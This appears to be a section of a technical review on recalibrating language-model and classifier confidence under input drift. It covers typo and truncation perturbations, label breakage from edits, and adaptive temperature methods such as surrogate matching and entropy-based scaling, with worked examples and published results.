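Whether a perturbation rate applies to characters or words matters as much as the rate itself. If a tenth of all characters change, about 41 percent of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, used a milder rule that misspells 5, 10 or 20 percent of the longer words and never changes "not", "no", "never" or "without". He tested typed-decision models, which read a text, a question and a list of options, then return a probability for every option in a single pass without generating text. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the highest rate lowered the accuracy of the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) by 10 points. ECE rose by 0.030, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.09, so the change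 in calibration could be zero.

Changing case or punctuation often does little harm, but the severity of an edit depends on the model and the task, so an engineer cannot look it up in a general table. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that stripping punctuation made almost no difference to two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, when they classified short requests such as "open temperature". (Those requests were already in lower case, so lower-casing could not have hurt.) But when a fine-tuned Laya classified Portuguese news articles as real or fake, removing punctuation lowered accuracy by 34.3 points, compared with 0.7 for lower-casing and 0.5 for typos. The fake articles in the training data had more quotation marks and exclamation marks, and the model had learned to rely on them.

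Truncation is the most doubtful of the seven perturbations. Khan and Misri (2026) used it as a stress test in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, keeping only the first half of each input. Half a customer complaint may still show that the complaint is about billing, but half an exam question often has no answer. Truncation belongs in the pool only where real inputs get cut off, for example by a length limit.

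A paraphrase changes most of the tokens and should keep the whole meaning. Another language model usually has to write it, and any mistakes that model makes become mistakes in the labels. Paraphrasing also has no rate that an engineer can raise, though the engineer can ask for freer rewording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) used paraphrases for a different purpose. It sampled several answers to different wordings of one question, which improved how well GPT-3.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is an improvement in ranking, and a model can rank its answers well while all its probabilities are too high.

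As a distracting passage, Delaunay adds one neutral sentence that shares no content words with the statement the model has to judge. The added sentence changed ECE by at most 0.05 on every dataset and model, as did lower-casing the text and removing its punctuation. A single irrelevant sentence is therefore probably too weak to change a fitted temperature much, though an engineer can add longer passages or more of them. *CaliDist* (2026) instead uses distractors to adjust confidence separately for each input.

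The effect of prompt format varies a lot between models. When Delaunay shuffled the order of the options, 11.1 percent of answers changed on the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 2.9 percent on the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, but at most 0.7 percent on two models with 9 billion parameters. Adding a multiple-choice question about the same text to the request changed 22.4 percent of the smallest model's yes-or-no answers when the added question came first, but only 0.9 percent when it came second. These edits cannot make the question itself ambiguous, so they are among the least likely to make labels wrong, as long as the answer key is updated to match the new order of the options.

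### What a broken label does to the map

The true-or-false statement "Sound does not travel through a vacuum" is true. If a random deletion removes "not", the statement becomes "Sound does travel through a vacuum", and the model correctly answers "false" with high confidence. The answer in the key is still "true", so the fitting procedure counts this correct answer as a confident mistake.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions, each with confidence 0.80, and gets 80 percent right. It is perfectly calibrated, so the right temperature is 1. Now suppose that edits reverse the meaning of 100 of the questions, and that the model handles these just as well.

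- 900 intact questions: the key marks 720 answers right
- 100 reversed questions: the model gets 80 right, which the key marks wrong, and 20 wrong, which the key marks right
- Measured accuracy: (720 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.74
- Log loss therefore selects the temperature that turns 0.80 into 0.74
- T = ln(0.80/0.20) / ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.386 / 1.046 ≈ 1.33

The model needed no correction, but its confidence is now six points too low on every question. The same fault has a larger effect on more accurate models. If a model is right 99 percent of the time and has a confidence of 0.99, reversing 5 percent of the questions lowers measured accuracy to 0.941 and raises the fitted T from 1 to about 1.66.

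If the rate of broken labels is known, an engineer can undo the average effect. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that each correct label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being replaced by one of the other $k-1$ options at random. Under that assumption the measured accuracy $\tilde{A}$ and the true accuracy $A$ satisfy

$$\tilde{A} = (1-\epsilon)\,A + \frac{\epsilon\,(1-A)}{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \epsilon/(k-1)}{1 - \epsilon - \epsilon/(k-1)}.$$

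With $\tilde{A} = 0.74$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, the formula gives 0.80. The correction needs only the average label error rate within each group of similar confidence and doesn't require identifying the wrong labels. But text edits mostly break the labels of questions that contain negations, numbers or exceptions, and they break more of them as severity rises, so the formula gives at best a rough estimate of the damage.

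Some edits instead destroy information needed to answer the question. If truncation leaves "Which gas makes up", the old label is not false, but nobody could work it out from the remaining text. The model's errors on such questions are real, and it should have low confidence in its answers. Including these questions in the calibration pool does harm when the same temperature is also used for complete questions.

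### Why a typo disturbs the input more than a missing word

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually does not include misspelled words. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "nature", which BERT's tokenizer keeps as one token. The misspelling "natuee" becomes three tokens, "nat", "ue" and "e", and "nat" has its own meaning, unrelated to nature. Deleting "nature" would have removed one token and left the neighbouring tokens unchanged.

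Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how corrupting text changes the predictions of 18 decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers corrupted 1,000 sentences from five sources at rates of up to 50 percent. For each sentence, they compared each model's next-token probabilities on the clean and corrupted text using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and at most about 0.69.

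Across the three language-model tokenizers, changing a tenth of the characters caused 66 to 71 token changes per 100 tokens of clean text, while deleting a tenth of the words caused 11. This sixfold gap is partly because changing 10 percent of characters affects many more words than deleting 10 percent of words, so the figures for a single edit are a better guide. One character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7.

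At the 10 percent rate, character noise changed the models' outputs more than word deletion did, with an average divergence of 0.30 versus 0.17 in a subset of the models. The models also differed more in how they responded to character noise. After Tao and colleagues rescaled each model's curve to start at the same point, the curves varied by 4.8 percent around their average under character noise and by 2.0 percent under word deletion. Larger models were not more resistant to the noise. Within the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 family, the divergence under character noise rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.362 at 72 billion.

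The number of changed tokens is only part of the explanation. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, a word edit moved a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit. This makes sense because "natuee" still contains most of the evidence for "nature", while a deleted word contains none.

A typo rate chosen for one model's perturbed validation set is a poor guess for another's, especially if the two models have different tokenizers. A word-deletion rate should carry over better, but it still needs checking because Tao and colleagues measured changes in output, not accuracy or calibration. They also worked only in English and did not test paraphrases.

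A large change in output can still be harmless to calibration if confidence falls along with accuracy. Brom searched for the single typo that would do most damage to each request, and found some mistakes made with low confidence and others made with high confidence. "Open temperature" led Laya to a weather query with probability 0.9993, while "open temprature" led it to play music with probability 0.33. But a Portuguese request about a cat groomer, misspelled by one letter, led it to start a game with probability 0.92. Across the Portuguese requests, one well-chosen typo per request changed 27.5 percent of the answers. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in high-confidence mistakes, but it also lowers confidence in correct answers with the same raw scores.

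### A recipe for multiple-choice questions

The following steps adapt the pooled fit to a four-option exam on which a model gets 85 percent of 600 labelled questions right.

1. *Split the questions before editing them.* Put 400 in a fitting group and 200 in a test group. If the split came after the editing, copies of one question could land in both groups and make the test too easy.
2. *Choose the edits.* Pick three or four that resemble what users might send and that seldom change the answer, such as keyboard typos, deleted words, missing capitals and punctuation, and an irrelevant passage. Keep at least two other kinds, say paraphrase and reordered options, for the final test only.
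3. *Protect the words that decide the answer.* Leave the options, numbers, units, symbols and negations alone, and reject any distracting passage that shares content words with the question.
4. *Tune severity by accuracy.* Run the model on the edited questions and adjust the rate until accuracy reaches a target, for instance 75, 65 and 55 percent, as in the image recipe. With 400 questions the standard error of a measured accuracy near 70 percent is about 2.3 points, so targets closer together than five points make little sense.
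5. *Check the labels on a sample.* Take 100 questions from the strongest level of each edit. Have a person compare each one with its original and judge whether the keyed option is still correct. If none is broken, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would lower a measured accuracy of 85 percent to about 82.6. If several are broken, weaken the edit or extend the list of protected words.
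6. *Pool the clean and edited copies and fit T.* Read the model's scores for A, B, C and D on every copy, then pick the T with the lowest log loss. The share of clean copies is a choice that strongly affects the result, so record it and try more than one value.
7. *Test on edits left out of the pool.* Use the 200 test questions, once clean and once for each reserved edit and strength. Compare raw confidence, the clean temperature and the pooled temperature by ECE and log loss, and report each condition separately. If the pooled temperature wins only on the kinds of edit it was fitted on, there is no reason to expect it to help with other drift.

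Step 4 may fail on a strong model. Brom's heaviest mixture, with typos in 20 percent of the words, swapped words and no punctuation, lowered Jev's accuracy in English only from 96.1 to 94.3 percent. Lowering such a model's accuracy to 55 percent might take edits so heavy that a person could not answer the questions either, so the low accuracy would come from missing information or broken labels. It is better to stop at the strongest edit that passes the label check and accept a narrower range. This pool would have a higher average accuracy than the image pool and so a smaller T, which may help, given how much the image version overcorrected on mild drift.

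Exams with mixed formats need more than one temperature. Khan and Misri found that Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five options. Using a single temperature for all questions raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while using one for each question type lowered it to 0.039. Ten labelled questions per type were nearly enough to fit a temperature, whereas histogram binning needed about 40 and isotonic regression about 80. Those counts are for clean questions, and ten edited copies of one question provide less information than ten different questions.

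Some services return probabilities but not scores. Raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the total gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the scores by $T$. Rounding can distort the result, though. In Khan and Misri's data, 99 percent of the twelve-option questions had at least one option rounded to zero, and the fitted temperature was 4.20, 2.84 or 2.25 depending on which tiny number replaced the zeros. The calls can be very cheap. Brom made 19,000 calls to Jev, on clean and noisy text, for 31 US cents, although a large general-purpose model would cost more.

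### What changes for free-form answers

A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no option letters whose scores a temperature could divide, and dividing the scores of every token would adjust the model's next-token probabilities instead. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) separates next-token calibration, which concerns how well a model predicts the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. The perturbed pool has to improve semantic calibration, so the engineer first picks a measure of confidence, such as the model's probability of "True" or the agreement among its sampled answers, and the recalibration map takes that number as its input. For a probability $p$, the engineer can divide $\ln(p/(1-p))$ by $T$ and convert back, or use Platt scaling.

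Sampling temperature is a separate setting that shares the name. It controls how varied the generated text is, and it needs to stay fixed while the calibration map is fitted, because changing it would change the answers.

Grading is a second source of wrong labels. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, but for free-form answers a person or another model has to decide whether "George Eliot", "Mary Ann Evans" and "Eliot, G." are the same. The grader should see the original question and the reference answer, because a grader shown the edited question may misread the same typo and mark a right answer wrong. The model being recalibrated also has to produce a new answer for every edited copy. Reusing its answer to the clean question would keep accuracy the same at every severity, so the map could not learn anything about drift from the pool.

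An edit can also change the instructions instead of the question. If typos garble "answer with a year only", the model may write a paragraph, and an automatic grader may reject it even though it contains the right year. The map would then learn to lower confidence in answers because of their format. The free-form tests in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* avoid this problem by holding the answer format fixed, so that only the questions change between fitting and testing. The same precaution works here if the edits change only the question. Format changes can be treated as a separate kind of drift, with their own results.

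### The upper-case test on a typed-decision model

The closest thing to a direct test of these ideas on recent models is a study that Mohammed Nayeem Khan and Aliyas Ahmad Misri of Intel published on 10 November 2026. It is mainly a tutorial on recalibrating Laya, a text encoder with 421 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. Its 1,065 questions cover support tickets, hardware faults, sentiment and similar topics. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each question to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing the first label. Khan and Misri dropped the questions whose two labels differed. "Accuracy" in the study therefore means agreement with a language model's labels. A different model agreed with 94 to 99 percent of the remaining labels, depending on the set.

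To test drift, Khan and Misri altered four of their seven question sets in six ways: typos at two rates, upper case, lower case without punctuation, truncation to the first half, and removal of emotional tone. They fitted one histogram map on the clean text and another on the altered text for comparison. Their error measure, macro-ECE, averages the ECE of each question type, so rare types count as much as common ones. They give detailed figures only for upper case, which was the worst of the six for Laya. The table includes Maya-v1, a version of Laya they fine-tuned on similar questions.

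| Model and text | Accuracy | No correction | Clean map | Map fitted on upper-case text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, clean text | 68% | 0.170 | | |
| Laya, upper case | 50% | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Maya-v1, clean text | | 0.056 | | |
| Maya-v1, upper case | 75% | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

The clean map cut Laya's error on upper-case text by 0.091, which is 63 percent of the 0.144 reduction from a map fitted on upper-case text. Khan and Misri say Maya-v1 shows the same pattern, but there the clean map achieved only 38 percent of the reduction (0.042 of 0.111). This may be because Laya was already badly calibrated on clean text, so much of the error its clean map removed was unrelated to the change of case. Maya-v1 started with little error, and nearly all of its error on upper-case text came from the shift.

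These figures are also rough. A histogram map scored on its own fitting data would have shown no error, so the 0.116 must come from questions held out of the fit. But the map fitted on clean text was tested on altered copies of the same questions, which makes the test easier than real deployment. Small groups inflate the numbers too. On the full set of questions, a perfectly calibrated model could by chance show an ECE of up to 0.14 in the 89-question type and 0.20 in the 25-question type. Some of the remaining 0.116 may therefore be sampling noise.

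The larger limitation for anyone preparing for unknown drift is that the upper-case map was tested only on upper-case text. Its error of 0.116 is what an engineer could reach after identifying the exact change and collecting labels for it. It doesn't show how a map fitted on typos would perform on truncated text, or how one fitted on all six alterations would perform on a seventh. Khan and Misri could have tested transfer among the six conditions without new labels, by fitting a map on each and testing it on the other five.

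They did test transfer between question sets, but on clean text. Temperatures fitted on six sets and applied to the seventh lowered macro-ECE from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when the fitting and test questions came from the same mixture. ECE rose on two of the seven sets, the multilingual one (0.058 to 0.092) and the one about urgency (0.143 to 0.156).

A short search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that fits a calibration map for a large language model on perturbed text and then tests it on different shifts, though one may exist. Of the obvious candidates, Delaunay fitted his temperatures only on clean inputs. Brom found that a confidence cut-off chosen on clean text to guarantee 95 percent accuracy failed under typos or mixed noise in 9 of 12 conditions for Jev. He advises including the noise of real traffic in calibration data, but he did not fit a map on noisy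 text.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a calibrator for language models on deliberately altered data, but it alters the model's scores and the labels instead of the text. During training, it divides the scores by a random temperature of 1 or more and replaces some true labels with labels drawn at random from a softened version of the model's own probabilities. The calibrator therefore trains on cases ranging from nearly perfect calibration to severe overconfidence. Leaving the text unchanged avoids the risk that an edit breaks a question's meaning. However, the training cases contain only the mismatches between confidence and accuracy that a temperature can generate, and real changes of input may produce others.

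## Choosing the temperature from a batch of new inputs

A pooled fit sets one temperature before any drift occurs, so the model's predictions tend to be underconfident under mild drift and overconfident under severe drift. After deployment, an engineer usually has plenty of new inputs but not the correct answers. Several methods use a batch of these inputs to decide how far to lower confidence. Most of the tests used image classifiers or two small text classifiers, so the evidence for large language models is again thin.

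### Matching the batch to a corrupted copy

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues proposed the simplest method, Surrogate Adaptive Calibration, in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. They conjecture that although drift changes the inputs in complicated ways, its effect on calibration is reflected in a single number, the model's confidence in its top answer. The method has four steps.

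1. Make six copies of the validation set: the original, and five versions damaged at rising strength by one corruption. They used pixelation.
2. Fit a temperature on each copy, and record the average raw confidence on that copy.
3. Run the model on the new batch and compute its average raw confidence.
4. Give the whole batch the temperature of the copy whose average confidence is closest.

A companion method, Surrogate Temperature Scaling, merges the six copies and fits one temperature to all of them. It is a pooled fit with pixelation instead of Gaussian noise, and it does not use the new inputs.

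Suppose a language model takes an exam with four options per question, and an engineer makes the five damaged copies by adding typos. For simplicity, suppose the model has the same raw confidence on every question in a copy, and the other three options share the remaining probability equally.

| Copy | Accuracy | Average raw confidence | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
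| Level 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Level 2 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Level 3 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Level 4 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| Level 5 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 2.09 |

A new batch has an average raw confidence of 0.82. The closest copy is level 3, so the batch gets T = 1.52, which lowers its average confidence to 0.65. The clean temperature would have lowered it only to 0.73. If the model gets about 65 percent of the batch right, as the match with level 3 suggests, the adaptive method removes nearly all of the calibration error.

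Fitting one temperature to the six merged copies gives T = 1.46. That would also have suited this batch, with a confidence of 0.67, but on an undamaged batch it gives a confidence of 0.79 when the accuracy is 0.85. The adaptive method matches an undamaged batch to the clean copy and leaves its confidence at 0.85.

A single temperature works less well when the inputs in a batch are damaged to different degrees. In the same example, suppose half the batch is clean and half is damaged to level 5. The average confidence is again 0.82, so every input gets T = 1.52. This leaves the clean half underconfident, with a confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the damaged half overconfident, with a confidence of 0.56 and an accuracy of 0.47. This is a reason to correct each input separately, for example based on its distance from familiar inputs.

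The method takes little compute and needs only the model's output probabilities. Two earlier methods, CPCS and TransCal, also need the model's internal features, because they train an extra classifier for each new kind of input and use it to weight the validation examples. Salvador and colleagues got similar results when they averaged the confidence of only 100 new images, and when they compared the whole distribution of confidences instead of the average.

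### Mixed results on natural shifts

Salvador and colleagues tested only corruptions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that neither training nor calibration had used. They report that both their methods beat every rival at every corruption strength. Later, when they separate the parts of the adaptive method, they write that the pooled version beats plain temperature scaling at high strengths but calibrates worse at low ones. This second claim conflicts with the first, but it fits what Zou and colleagues found for the pooled fit on Gaussian noise and is the better one to plan around.

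The table gives ECE in percent on natural shifts. The last row averages six classifiers, each trained with a different method. These averages were computed for this report from the separate results.

| Test data | Raw confidence | Clean temperature | Adaptive | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 8.77 | 4.81 | 4.44 | 4.71 |
| ImageNet-V2, threshold 0.7 | 4.88 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.39 |
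| ImageNet-V2, top images | 3.23 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.29 | 16.09 | 10.71 | 15.86 |
| Office-Home, average of 12 shifts | 13.95 | 13.89 | 14.32 | 12.47 |
| VisDA-2017, average of 6 classifiers | 22.81 | 23.04 | 17.21 | 14.06 |

On ImageNet, the adaptive method improves calibration substantially only on black-and-white sketches, and an error of 10.71 percent remains even there. This is possibly because its temperature cannot exceed the one fitted on its most damaged copy, and the strongest pixelation may be milder than the change from photographs to sketches. The three ImageNet-V2 sets closely resemble the original test set, so there was little drift to correct and the differences are too small to matter.

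Office-Home has photographs, clip art, paintings and product pictures of 65 kinds of object, and each test moves a classifier from one style to another. The adaptive method did slightly worse on average than plain temperature scaling. On four of the twelve moves, the two methods had the same ECE to two decimals, almost certainly because the adaptive method picked the clean copy of the validation images. One of these was the move from art to clip art, where the ECE was 28.08 percent. The classifier was badly overconfident on the clip art, but its average confidence was still closest to that on the clean validation images.

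This may be because Salvador and colleagues trained the classifiers with domain adaptation, which uses labelled images of one style and unlabelled images of the other and pushes the network to treat the two alike. A network that has learned to treat clip art like paintings may well be equally confident about both, whether or not it is right. The pooled method, which ignores the new images, had the lowest error on six of the twelve moves. TransCal had the lowest average (11.25 percent), though on ImageNet-Sketch its ECE was 52.24.

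### Blending two temperatures

Zou and colleagues replace the choice among six copies with a sliding scale between two maps. They fit the first on the ordinary validation set. For the second they keep all the validation images that the classifier gets wrong and only one correct image for every ten wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of about 9 percent. No image needs corrupting. For temperature scaling, the blended temperature satisfies

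$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new batch}}{\text{average confidence on the validation set}}.$$

In the exam example, $\alpha$ is 0.82/0.92 = 0.89. If the hard set has chance accuracy, $1/T_{\text{hard}}$ is zero, so T is 1.25/0.89 = 1.40 and the batch's confidence becomes 0.68.

For a ResNet-152, this adaptive blend lowered the ECE of temperature scaling from 15.8 to 10.4 percent on sketches and from 10.5 to 6.7 percent on paintings and other renditions. Salvador and colleagues found almost the same gain on sketches with a different network and rule, which makes the result more believable. With the spline map, the blend cut the error on sketches to 6.9 percent, about a point lower than the pooled fit on noise. Its errors on the three sets of ordinary photographs were 2.8, 2.0 and 1.1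 percent, all well below those of the pooled fit. On renditions, the pooled fit was better by about four points. Using the new batch to choose the temperature therefore avoided most of the harm on easy images but gave up some of the gain on hard ones.

The loss on hard images is partly due to the formula. Average confidence cannot fall to zero, so $\alpha$ cannot either, and the hard map never gets full weight. Zou and colleagues compared their $\alpha$ with the best value for each test set, which can be found only with labels. Their $\alpha$ was close to the best value for photographs of normal difficulty and further off for sketches and for photographs selected to be hard.

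### Multiplying the temperature by a shift score

The best-known version for text is by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (AAAI 2023), which studies classifiers built on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. The paper first tests BERT on Emotion, a set of English Twitter messages sorted into six feelings. On clean text, BERT had an accuracy of 93 percent and an ECE of 0.020. With character edits at a noise level of 10 percent, accuracy fell to 84 percent and ECE rose to 0.099. A temperature fitted on clean text lowered that ECE only to 0.096. At 30 percent noise, accuracy was 52 percent and ECE was 0.291, or 0.284 with the clean-text temperature. That temperature helped so little because BERT was already well calibrated on clean messages, so the fitted T was close to 1.

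Their remedy is to enlarge the clean temperature $T_c$ in proportion to a measured shift $d$:

$$T_n = (1 + d)\,T_c.$$

If there is no shift, $d$ is zero and the clean temperature stands. They compute $d$ in two ways.

The first uses *entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Each text's score is the entropy of the model's output on the noisy version minus the entropy on the clean version, divided by the clean entropy. The average score over all texts is $d$. If noise doubles every text's entropy, $d$ is 1 and the temperature doubles.

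The second is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two collections of points. A kernel function $k(a,b)$ scores how alike two points are. The Gaussian kernel used here gives 1 for identical points and nearly 0 for distant ones. For collections P and Q,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{average } k \text{ within P} + \text{average } k \text{ within Q} - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between P and Q}.$$

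The points in P and Q are the model's outputs on clean and on noisy text. When the two collections look the same, the points in P are as similar to those in Q as to each other, and the sum is zero. Because the kernel never exceeds 1, MMD is at most about 1.41. This score can therefore multiply the temperature by at most about 2.41, while the entropy score has no such limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on Emotion, AG-News (news articles in four topics) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). They altered the test texts in four ways, each at five strengths: editing characters, substituting synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, substituting words with similar vector representations, and mixing synonym replacement with word insertion, swapping and deletion. The table shows ECE averaged over all twenty conditions.

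| Task and model | Raw | Clean temperature | Clean ensemble temperature | Entropy score | MMD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.133 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
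| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.068 | 0.163 |
| Average | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The entropy score did better than both clean fits in all six rows. Zhang and colleagues report a 46 percent gain over ensemble temperature scaling, the mean of the six separate reductions. Comparing the two averages in the last row gives 52 percent. On Emotion with BERT, the gain came from the stronger noise. At the mildest of the five strengths, the entropy score and the clean ensemble temperature performed about equally.

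The formula has no derivation, so the right temperature need not grow linearly with either score. The two scores can also give very different temperatures for the same texts. On QNLI with BERT, the entropy score gave an average T of 3.51 and the MMD score 2.30, and the smaller value had the lower error. On Emotion, the MMD score raised T only from 1.03 to 1.39, far too little, while the entropy score raised it to 2.69. An engineer would need labels to tell which score suits a task. Zhang and colleagues also report only ECE, so their results do not show whether the probabilities improved by log loss or the Brier score.

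### The missing clean version

The score as Zhang and colleagues define it also cannot be computed after deployment, because both formulas compare each noisy text with the clean text it came from. Zhang and colleagues have these pairs because they made the noise themselves, but a deployed model receives only the noisy text, such as "im feeIling quite sMda".

Comparing the average entropy of the new batch with that of the clean validation set instead gives a different number. For example, one text's entropy might rise from 0.05 to 0.30 and another's from 0.60 to 0.72.

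- Paired score: the rises are 500 percent and 20 percent, so $d$ = 2.6 and T is multiplied by 3.6.
- Unpaired score: average entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.51, so $d$ = 0.57 and T is multiplied by 1.57.

Texts about which the model was nearly certain before the noise dominate the paired score, because a small absolute rise is a large relative one for them. The published errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the unpaired version would work. MMD is easier to adapt because it is defined for any two collections of points, but an unpaired MMD also registers changes that need no softening, such as a batch with more sports news and less business news. The matching and blending methods do not have this problem, because they compare averages from the start.

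Another option is to reconstruct the clean version with a spelling corrector. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, used a standard correction tool for a different purpose, to give the model corrected text to answer. They removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added keyboard typos, changing up to about 10 percent of the words, and tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The tool repaired part of the damage. Combining corrected text with a temperature fitted on clean text gave a lower log loss and Brier score than either alone in all twelve combinations of model and noise level. If a corrector can supply a usable clean version, it makes more sense to answer that version than to use it only to measure how much to doubt the original.

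The same study casts doubt on the need for an adaptive temperature under light typos. Yu and colleagues fitted separate temperatures on clean, lightly edited and more heavily edited questions, and the three were similar for each model. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points. On these questions, the clean temperature lowered the ECE of the smallest Gemma model from 24.2 to 5.6 percent and that of the largest Qwen model from 4.6 to 1.5 percent. BERT, by contrast, lost ten points of accuracy at the first noise level, so a method that seems useful on BERT may have little left to correct on a recent model, at least for typos this sparse.

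Shen and colleagues' *Thermometer* learns from a collection of labelled tasks to predict the temperature for a new task from its unlabelled inputs, without using perturbations. On LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, ECE over 57 exam subjects fell as the number of training tasks grew, and one temperature for the whole task worked better than one for each question. *Thermometer* is a batch method built for language models. It relies on the new task resembling the training tasks, whereas the other methods rely on drift resembling a corruption.

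### When the outputs hide the errors

Every score described so far is computed from the model's own outputs. The methods assume that a given drop in accuracy comes with about the same drop in confidence, or rise in entropy, as it did on the corrupted validation data. Afrin and Shihab's proof rules out any guarantee without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that accuracy on new inputs can be worked out from labelled old data and unlabelled new data only under assumptions strong enough to fix how the new inputs relate to their correct answers.

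Two ordinary kinds of drift can look exactly alike. Suppose a classifier marks a support message as a complaint if it contains the word "refund". In the validation set, half the messages are complaints, and the word appears in 90 percent of complaints and 30 percent of other messages, so the classifier is right 80 percent of the time. In the new batch, 78 percent of messages contain the word, up from 60 percent, and either kind of drift could explain the increase.

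- Complaints have become more common, and people word them as before. Then 80 percent of the new messages are complaints, and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.
- The word has become more common, but it means the same when it appears. A message with "refund" is still a complaint 75 percent of the time, and one without it is still something else 87.5 percent of the time. Accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 0.78.

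No method can tell the two cases apart without labels, and collecting more messages does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a larger unlabelled sample describes the inputs more precisely but does not reveal how the labels arose.

In practice the outputs often do carry the information. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of validation answers above it equals the model's validation accuracy. They then estimate accuracy on a new batch as the share of its answers above that threshold. Across image and text datasets, with both artificial and natural shifts, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. An engineer could choose the T that lowers the batch's average confidence to the estimated accuracy. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) adds some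 support from language models. It reports that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens held up much better under a change of questions than confidence estimators trained on labelled examples. But this result only compares estimators, and even the best estimator's average may not fall as accuracy does.

The clearest failure comes from a diffusion language model, which starts from hidden text and reveals words in any order. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, on 400 school mathematics problems with and without swapped characters. With the swaps, accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982.

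With these figures, the blending formula gives $\alpha$ = 0.982/0.988 = 0.994, so the model would keep almost exactly its clean temperature after losing a third of its accuracy. The matching method would have to choose between copies whose average confidences differ by thousandths. A relative score is more sensitive, because the probability left over for other answers rose by half, from 0.012 to 0.018. But there is no reason to expect a rise of that size to correspond to a drop in accuracy from 56 to 37 percent.

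Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model silently turns a misspelled problem into a different but coherent one and solves that one consistently, so its confidence reflects the coherence of the solution. A simple classifier reading the network's internal states could tell clean prompts from noisy ones almost perfectly, but the reported confidence does not reflect this information. Ordinary left-to-right models can also be miscalibrated under the same noise. LLaMA 3 8B had an accuracy of 0.315 and an ECE of 0.576.

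Even the right temperature would have fixed only part of the problem. Fitting a temperature on 200 labelled problems reduced LLaDA's ECE under noise from 0.610 to 0.133, with the fitted value at the limit of its search range. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. A single temperature for a whole batch cannot change how the answers rank by confidence, so a cut-off on the corrected confidence would still accept nearly as many wrong answers as before.

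Language models can also be confidently wrong on error-free text. Delaunay tested his typed-decision models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built so that shared words point to the wrong answer. For models of every size, miscalibration was worse on these correctly spelled pairs than on text with typos and other surface edits. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that the training that turns a language model into an assistant raises its confidence to 0.95 or more on thousands of its errors, most of all on questions about little-known subjects. If users began asking about obscure people instead of famous ones, accuracy would drop and average confidence might hardly change.

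Sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagree in meaning did not help in that study. The probability that this measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one was 0.78 on untuned models and 0.51 on tuned models.

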